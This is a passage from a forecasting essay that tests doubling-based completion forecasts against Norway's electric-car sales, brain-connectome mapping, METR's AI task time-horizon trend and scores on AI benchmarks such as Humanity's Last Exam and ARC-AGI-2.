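Only chess and the main part of the genome finished close to the forecast date, and theirs are the only rows without a "no". Having few doublings left seems to be the least important condition. Nuclear power and fusion both stalled despite long records and few doublings left. In 1965, Moore correctly forecast about ten more doublings after seeing fewer than six.

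### What a failed condition does to the date

The argument requires a finite total, because without one there is no completion date to forecast. An error in estimating that total changes the forecast little, since each factor of two adds only one doubling.

If the last part of a task is harder than the rest, forecasters can still calculate the delay as long as the odds of success keep doubling at the same rate as before, as with the extra nines of reliability for self-driving cars (going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, for example). The calculation fails when the last part needs a new method, as the last 8 per cent of the genome did.

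A short record does not change the central forecast date, but it widens the range around it. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the amount of widening.

A forecast of the wrong measure doesn't predict the benefit, even if its date is exactly right. The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early, but that was almost no help in predicting when the software would arrive.

The argument fails worst when the cause of the growth runs out, because the forecaster then has no growth rate to put into the formula. The long delay to the fusion machine ITER, for example, depended on negotiations and budgets that no curve could have predicted.

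All five conditions come from cases with known outcomes, so it is not surprising that they fit those cases. Three ratings on five conditions allow 243 patterns, and the table has only eleven rows. Two cases that were not used to choose the conditions provide a better test. One is Norway's electric cars, which are only a partial test because their success is already well known. The other is mapping the wiring of a mouse or human brain, which nobody yet knows when scientists will finish.

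### Norway's electric cars

Energi og Klima's *Stadig fleire land med tosifra elbilandel i 2021* reports that electric cars passed one per cent of new car sales in Norway in 2011. In 2012 sales doubled from 2,242 to 4,679, according to a count in Vaggen Malvik (2013) that includes some plug-in hybrids. Fortune (2025) puts the electric share for 2012 at 2.8 per cent. So at the end of 2012 a forecaster had a completion fraction of 2.8 per cent and a doubling time of about one year.

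The table compares forecasts made from those two numbers with the actual shares. The actual shares come from the Norwegian EV Association (2018) for 2013 to 2017, Stokke (2026) in *Bilåret 2025* for 2019 to 2025, and Goodlede's *Over 20,000 new EVs* (2026) for the latest year.

| Year | Actual share | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2013 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
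| 2014 | 12.5% | 11% | 10% |
| 2015 | 17.1% | 22% | 19% |
| 2016 | 15.7% | 45% | 32% |
| 2017 | 20.8% | 90% | 48% |
| 2018 | over 30% | past 100% | 65% |
| 2019 | 42.4% | – | 79% |
| 2020 | 54.3% | – | 88% |
| 2021 | 64.5% | – | 94% |
| 2022 | 79.3% | – | 97% |
| 2023 | 82.4% | – | 98% |
| 2024 | 88.9% | – | 99% |
| 2025 | 95.9% | – | 99.6% |
| January–November 2026 | 98% | – | 99.8% |

The exponential forecast predicted that electric cars would take the whole market in 5.2 years, but they took 13 years to reach 96 per cent. The logistic forecast reaches 96 per cent after 9.7 years, so the ceiling on market share accounts for about four and a half years of the delay and slower doubling accounts for the other three. The exponential forecast was still far more accurate than a straight line through 2011 and 2012, which predicted about 70 years.

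Most of the slowdown came between 2014 and 2017, when the odds took 3.4 years to double. Norway had cut taxes on plug-in hybrids, which grew from about 1 per cent of sales in 2014 to 18.4 per cent in 2017. The EV Association also says long waiting times for electric cars held back their sales in 2017. An S-curve fitted in 2016, just after electric cars' share had fallen, would probably have levelled off below 20 per cent.

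Energi og Klima names lower purchase taxes as the main driver of Norway's switch to electric cars. Electric car buyers paid no purchase tax or VAT, while buyers of petrol and diesel cars paid heavy taxes. Other countries had access to much the same cars, yet in Stokke's figures for the first three quarters of 2024, electric cars had 88 per cent of the market in Norway, 48 in Denmark, 34 in Sweden and 13 in Germany. Van sales also suggest that taxes mattered. Most van buyers are businesses, which can usually reclaim VAT anyway, so the exemption saves them little. In August 2026, 98.7 per cent of Norway's new cars were electric, but only 44.9 per cent of its new vans were (Ackx 2026, *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%*). Some of that gap may come from vans' heavier loads and smaller choice of models.

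But tax breaks alone did not get people to buy electric cars. Norway had exempted them from import tax since 1990 and from VAT since 2001, and hardly anyone bought one until carmakers began selling mass-produced models there in 2011.

The government has since started to withdraw the support. According to the law firm CMS, buyers have paid VAT since 2023 on the part of the price above 500,000 kroner (about €43,000), and the threshold fell to 300,000 in January 2026. So far this has mainly changed when people buy. Dealers registered 35,188 new cars in December 2025, and the European Alternative Fuels Observatory (2026) reports that registrations in January were about 76 per cent lower than a year before. Buyers were rushing again in late 2026 ahead of another cut, and the rush probably raised the electric share a little. Demand for electric cars will face a harder test in 2028, when full VAT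 is due to apply, according to the Norwegian Road Federation's (OFV) market report *Verdirapport 4. kvartal 2025*.

Applying the conditions strictly would have made a 2012 forecast for electric cars in Norway too pessimistic. The total was clear, but the record was very short, and nobody knew whether ordinary drivers would be harder to win over than enthusiasts. The cause of the growth was also insecure, because parliament had promised the tax breaks only until 2018 or until there were 50,000 electric cars. Norway reached 50,000 in April 2015, and politicians kept most of the support. A forecast can therefore succeed even when a condition is doubtful, and in this case the doubt was a reason to watch whether politicians would extend the tax breaks.

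The share of new sales also overstates the change on the roads. Only a third of Norway's 2.9 million cars were electric at the end of 2025. At the average rate since 2010, about 153,000 new cars a year, replacing the whole fleet would take about 19 years. The measure differs from the goal here, but a forecaster can calculate the delay because cars wear out at a fairly predictable rate.

### Maps of brain wiring

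A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers usually cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading.

The first connectome, published in 1986, mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Lab Manager's *Researchers Map the Entire Brain of an Adult Fruit Fly* reports that a 2020 map of half a fruit fly's brain had 25,000 neurons and a 2024 map of a female fly's whole brain had about 140,000. The largest connectome so far covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord and has 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe it in *A connectomics milestone* as the product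 of a decade's collaboration.

The record rose from 302 neurons to 166,000 in forty years, which is 9.1 doublings, or one every 4.4 years. Since 2020 it has doubled every 2.2 years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain 86 billion.

| Brain | Doublings left | Date at 2.2 years each | Date at 4.4 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 8.7 | 2046 | 2065 |
| Human | 19.0 | 2068 | 2110 |

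Measuring by volume leaves almost the same number of doublings. In 2025 researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with 523 million connections between 200,000 cells, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. That is 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, which leaves nine doublings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar piece of human cortex at 0.00007 per cent of a human brain, which leaves about twenty. But people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in the mouse sample and 104 of roughly 16,000 in the human one, so neither map is finished by the standard of the fly maps.

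In brain mapping, the total number of neurons is known, at least for a map of one animal. The remaining work is harder than the work done so far, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. The next complete map, of a zebrafish larva, won't raise the record for neurons mapped, because that brain has only about 100,000.

Cost is the best guide to whether the growth can last. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for inflation, a finished neuron cost $16,500 in the worm and about $100 in recent zebrafish work, so the cost halved about every 5.4 years. At those prices, the worm map cost $5 million and a map the size of the male fly's would cost $17 million, so spending per map has risen only about threefold. A mouse map would cost $7 billion today. If the cost per neuron keeps halving at this rate, a mouse map will cost about $600 million in 2046 or $50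 million in 2065, and a human map in 2068 would still cost about $40 billion. The mouse and human figures are probably too low because mammalian neurons are large.

Faster progress is possible because most of the cost of mapping a brain is human labour. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a map of a mouse brain might take 100,000 person-years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the report's cost estimates as $7–21 billion for proofreading and $200–300 million for imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues say that, for samples of a cubic millimetre, the latest AI methods have since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, mapping a mouse brain would now cost $400–600 million.

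Wellcome recommended aiming to complete the mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. The genome's planners also moved faster than the exponential trend, but they had a committed funder. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress cut the budget of the American programme that supports much of this work by 40 per cent and then by another 20 per cent, leaving it with about half its money.

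For the mouse brain, the conditions support a forecast with a wide range, from about 2035 to 2065. The human brain still requires twice as many doublings as have been observed so far, and nobody has offered to fund them, so the dates in the table are calculations rather than forecasts.

Knowing when the brain's wiring will be fully mapped would not tell us when the brain will be understood. Biologists have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, yet *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes a grand synthesis of its genes, wiring and behaviour as still "elusive". A connectome shows which neurons connect but reveals little about the chemical signals that change how they respond.

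### Checking a completion forecast

A reader can apply the conditions to any claim of this kind in six steps.

1. Write down the total and its unit, then look up the share already done. Kurzweil's 2016 solar forecast started from a share nine times too high.
2. Ask what reaching the total would deliver. If the benefit needs something more, forecast that separately or give no date for it.
3. Compare the remaining cases with the finished ones. Where reliability matters, decide how many failures are acceptable and count the doublings of the odds needed to get there. Look for a lower ceiling in outside facts, because, as Sandberg and colleagues warn, fitting one to data that contain no information about it gives only "spurious certainty".
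4. Find out what drives the next few doublings, what they will cost and who has agreed to pay. If one of them depends on a decision that nobody has made, give an earliest date and name the decision.
5. Count the doublings left and the doublings seen. If more are left, treat the range in the next step as too narrow.
6. Work out three dates. For the early one, let the share double at its average rate until it reaches the total. For the middle one, let the odds double at their average rate up to an agreed finish, such as 95 per cent. For the late one, do the same with the slowest rate that has lasted for several years.

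In Norway, the share was 20.8 per cent at the end of 2017. It had doubled every 1.7 years since 2012, which gives an early date of 2021. The odds had doubled every 1.6 years on average, and reaching 95 per cent required 6.2 more doublings of the odds, which gives a middle date of 2027. The slower growth after 2014 gives a late date of 2038. The share passed 95 per cent in 2025.

The same steps at the end of 2014 would have given a middle date of 2020, five years too early, because the record didn't yet include a slow stretch. With so few years of data, Farmer and Lafond's backtests give a better margin of error, about four years either way here. Even that range would have narrowly missed, ending just before 2025, but about a third of such ranges are expected to miss.

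All three dates depend on the trend lasting, so the forecast also needs a probability that it will. If this can't be estimated from the trend's causes, it can be estimated roughly from the trend's age. On this estimate, the forty-year trend in brain maps has a 68 per cent chance of lasting the 19 years to the earlier mouse date in the table, and a 51 per cent chance of lasting the 38 years to the later one.

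## How long a task AI can complete: the time-horizon trend

AI forecasters most often extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system has an even chance of completing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the first time horizons in March 2025 and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The New York Times has compared the trend to Moore's law. A time horizon, like a transistor count, has no fixed total, so forecasters have to choose a threshold for completion, such as a month of work.

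### How METR measures it

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks it was using in early 2026. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

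For each AI system, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. METR (2026) gives the equation in a research note on its modelling assumptions:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The equation is simpler when written for the odds of success:

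p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, was a little over an hour. These horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6, which gives the following predictions.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
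|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 4.4 | 82% |
| 4 hours | 1.9 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.44 | 30% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 0.21 | 17% |

None of METR's tasks at the time took longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

With this β, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The horizon has no upper limit, and if it keeps doubling at a constant rate, the odds on any fixed task also grow exponentially, so the success rate on that task follows a logistic curve.

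A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because people could easily divide them up.

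### The doubling time has shortened

METR has changed its tasks twice since the first results, and the estimated doubling time has become shorter each time.

| Published | Tasks and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First set of tasks, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Larger set, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Larger set, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
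| November 2026 | New, longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the shortening in doubling time may come from the change of tasks, but progress also sped up on the older tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

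METR needed new tasks because its older set had too few long ones to measure the best models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the older set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. For Opus 4.6 there were so few longer tasks that the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older tasks.

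Near that limit, the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it fell to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the estimate to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

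The new tasks take people much longer, and more of them are open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice problems, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. The doubling every 3.6 months is therefore much better evidence about work a program can check than about work that requires judgement.

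### Reanalyses of METR's data

Multiplying every horizon by the same number would move the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. This explains most of the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. People vary a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as that variation would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

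An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon is about 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by a little over four months at the latest rate. An error in the doubling time would matter more. ErnestScribbler names one possible source of such an error. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for an average professional, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. Outsiders can't test this without more data from METR.

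METR's own analysis found a problem that works in the opposite direction. About 80 per cent of individual human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and expert estimates were even less accurate. With data this noisy, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the longest horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Only the strongest models have horizons near the top of the range, so the overestimates would make recent growth look too fast.

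In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks for 26 AI systems, without using the time humans took to set the scale, and then compared difficulty with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

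Their finding is compatible with the exponential trend, which they say they don't dispute. Their direct measure of each system's ability, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes, closely matched METR's chart. But the finding weakens the case for extrapolating the trend to much longer tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily as tasks lengthen from 30 hours to a month, or whether it flattens again or rises steeply somewhere in that range.

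Even on the existing tasks, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend: growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

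### Forecasts that were too low and too high

In March 2025, METR forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The best model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would happen in the middle of 2029. METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, though it had only six data points for that estimate.

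The table compares both rates with what happened. The measured horizons come from two versions of METR's tasks, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
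| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours |

After a year, the seven-month trend's prediction was about four times too low, and even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 was well above it. The four-month trend was very close until November 2025 and lies inside the interval for February 2026. METR's five-year forecast isn't due until 2030, but it now looks cautious. According to Cotra, by March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though people had specified these projects unusually precisely.

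Other forecasts were too high. Greenblatt recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that companies would scale up reinforcement learning so fast that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not jumped. The first model with a measured horizon above eight hours was Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5.

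In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. By 2027 in the scenario, AI can do software tasks that take people years. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as the world's population does in von Foerster's formula. For example, if the first doubling took four months and each one was 10 per cent shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months.

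The *AI 2027* curve was for 80 per cent success. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter read it as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would close the gap that year. None did, and by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had reached only a little over an hour. The curve still seems to have been too high later in 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with METR-style horizons for recent models, inferred from their scores on other benchmarks, and the *AI 2027* figures are about three times as long. At the latest doubling time, that puts the actual horizon about six months behind the scenario.

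*AI 2027* is mainly about AI speeding up AI research, and its authors now think this is happening ahead of the scenario. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that estimate is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A forecast can therefore overestimate the time horizon while underestimating the research speedup that people wanted to predict from it.

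Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the most precise dated forecast. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours, extended the long-run trend to get a little under 20, and raised that figure in case the recent speed-up was real. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. By March she no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours.

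If the time horizon grew for ten more months from February's 12 hours, it would reach 32 hours at the old doubling time of seven months, 60 hours at 131 days and 82 hours at 3.6 months. Naam's figures put the best 80 per cent horizon at about 27 hours by September. The 50 per cent horizon is always longer, so these figures also suggest that her first estimate was too low. Her revised estimate is a little above the 82 hours given by the fastest trend, but well within the uncertainty in February's starting point.

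### A turning point in June 2025

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania forecast a slowdown. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. The leading models released on either side of that date, o3 in April and Grok 4 in July, had horizons of about 1.5 and 1.8 hours, so the ceiling must have been around three and a half hours.

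Models had already passed that level. The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, but METR had added Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, on 19 December, seven weeks before the paper's date. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon was more than three times the implied ceiling.

The early turning point came partly from how Ge and colleagues measured the curve's errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally in any year. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself, in hours, and minimised the squared error. If a curve puts GPT-4's four-minute horizon at eight minutes, it misses by four minutes and the squared error is 16. If it also misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10 per cent, the squared error is about 188, nearly twelve times as much. The fit therefore depended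 almost entirely on the last few models rather than the years of doubling before them. Over such a short stretch, an exponential curve, a straight line and the middle of a logistic curve are hard to tell apart.

On that measure, the logistic curve had an error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR fitted its curve to minimise a different error. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They describe plateauing as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

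Their second model is more interesting because it has a cause behind it. It treats the horizon as the product of what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning and how much reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow a logistic curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason step by step. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the product may look like one smooth exponential even as base ability levels off and reasoning starts to grow quickly. The model fitted to METR's data puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its overall forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

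The paper also proves a result about a simplified version in which k logistic curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, are multiplied together. Before the first inflection point, the product grows k times as fast as a single curve. It then loses roughly one curve's worth of growth at each inflection point and flattens after the last. Growth in this version can only slow down, but measured growth sped up, with the doubling time falling from seven months to less than four. The fitted model can speed up for a while because its reasoning term starts near zero and at first hardly affects the total.

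By November 2026, the horizon on METR's new tasks was still growing exponentially, and faster than before. This is only moderate evidence against the forecast plateau, because the two forecasts had been due to diverge just four months earlier. The researchers also said that a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep the exponential growth going. A supporter of the model could therefore add a third logistic curve for whatever drove progress in 2026. The model would then become Kurzweil's series of S-curves, and the forecaster would still have to estimate when the next curve will begin.

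### When might AI reach a month of work?

A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could reliably measure. Those doublings would take about 12 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. Models were reaching the 16-hour limit in May 2026, so they would reach a working month in the spring of 2027 or 2028.

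A month is an arbitrary threshold, though, with no special significance in METR's data. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings instead of 3.4, which means 25 or 49 months, depending on the doubling time.

The required success rate matters just as much. With the β of 0.6 that fits Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon is a tenth of the 50 per cent one, or 3.3 doublings behind. The wait for AI that can complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time would therefore be about twice as long, at 24 months for the faster rate and 47 for the slower. This gap is uncertain, because other reasonable curves can double the 80 per cent horizon. METR (2026) notes that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so a model that improves at very hard tasks can get a lower 80 per cent horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one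 would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Of the five conditions for a completion forecast, AI time horizons best meet the one about the number of doublings left. The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 7.5 doublings in under three years. The forecast needs 3.4 more, less than half the number already recorded. The age of the trend is also fairly reassuring. If the faster growth began in 2023, the rule based on a trend's age implies about a 75 per cent chance that it will last another year.

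The horizon only partly measures what people want. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares an AI system to a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Companies' figures for their own research work give far shorter horizons. METR has also found that horizons are growing exponentially in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

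It is unclear whether the remaining doublings will be harder. Cotra suggests they could be easier because longer tasks are easier to divide. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long software project usually has parts that different people could do. If most long projects can be split this way, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

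Her argument also creates a problem for the threshold. METR counts something as a long task only if people can't easily divide it into independent pieces. If nearly all month-long projects divide easily, there are few true month-long tasks to test, and reaching a 167-hour horizon would mean less than it seems to. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a month-long task would be one that a company could not finish in less than a month, even by adding people.

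The poor results on designing tests and judging arguments suggest that some long tasks will be harder. A month of research involves deciding what to work on, often without knowing for weeks whether the decision was right. Longer projects probably include more such decisions, and companies can't yet train models on them as easily as on programs that pass or fail a test.

### Dependence on computing power

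The horizon has grown while companies have rapidly increased the computing power they use to train AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model the horizon as depending on training compute and the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to find them. Both the horizon and computing power grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given that steady growth, the model implies that the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power.

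If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon's doubling time would therefore double, and the horizon would take 24 months to reach a working month instead of 12. The forecast would fail even if companies only slowed their expansion of data centres, as they eventually must if spending on computing keeps growing faster than the economy. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, the paper finds that a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success could arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

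This delay may be too long, because the model is built on the assumption that AI can't speed up its own development without more computing power, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI already helps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from additional research labour, unhindered by a shortage of computing power, contradicts the strongest claims that such a shortage limits progress. But he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, once AI can do so much of the research that experiments have to wait for chips.

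Much of the computing power relevant to a forecast of 3.4 doublings is in data centres that companies have already built or ordered, so the cause of growth is more secure than it was for fusion in the 1980s. A forecast of seven doublings, to tasks that take a working year, depends more on data centres that companies have not yet financed.

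## Percentage scores on AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks scored out of 100 per cent. Unlike the time horizon, they have a fixed total, so Kurzweil's argument applies to them directly. Scores on four well-known benchmarks were below 10 per cent at some point in 2025 and have since risen far enough to check completion forecasts made from the early scores.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of specialist questions, now numbering 2,500, because models already scored over 90 per cent on popular older tests. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems that typically take a researcher hours and sometimes days. The scores below are for Tier 4, its hardest set. In ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The Remote Labor Index (RLI)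 consists of real freelance projects, such as animations and product designs.

| Benchmark | Three early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025), 20% (April 2025), 25% (August 2025) | 38% (November 2025), 57% (April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8.3% (August 2025), 12.5% (October 2025), 18.8% (November 2025) | 31% (January 2026), 88% (June 2026), 98% (September 2026) |
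| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (April 2025), 16% (July 2025), 18% (October 2025) | 54% (December 2025), 85% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025), 3.75% (November 2025), 4.17% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |

The Humanity's Last Exam scores are for models without web search or other tools. Epoch AI corrected many of the FrontierMath problems before the last two scores, which come from Digital Applied (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The RLI scores up to July 2026 are from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The second and third are dated by the month of the model's release. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest RLI score, which is Anthropic's figure for its own model, Claude Fable 5.2.

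The next table shows what a forecaster would have calculated from the early scores. The logistic forecasts extrapolate the average growth rate of the odds between the first and third scores.

| Benchmark | Finish date, doubling from first two scores | Finish date, doubling from first and third | Logistic forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | September 2025 | May 2026 | 61% in April 2026 | 57% |
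| FrontierMath Tier 4 | August 2026 | May 2026 | 84% in September 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | October 2025 | April 2026 | 45% in February 2026 | 85% |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | March 2028 | 13% in November 2026 | 41% |

Two scores were too few to forecast when models would finish a benchmark. On the forecast finish dates, models scored about 25 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 16 per cent on the RLI. Only the FrontierMath forecast was good. Adding a third score moved the RLI's forecast finish date by 20 months.

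Based on three scores, the logistic forecast was close for Humanity's Last Exam and too low for the other three benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-2 and the RLI, even a forecast of doubling without a ceiling was too low. Most of the failed forecasts for nuclear power, fusion and solar energy were too high.

Doubling times estimated from early scores are unreliable partly because those scores rest on very few successes. The first three RLI scores correspond to 6, 9 and 10 projects out of 240. The doubling time between the first and third scores would have been 3 months if the first agent had happened to complete two fewer projects, and 12 months if it had completed two more.

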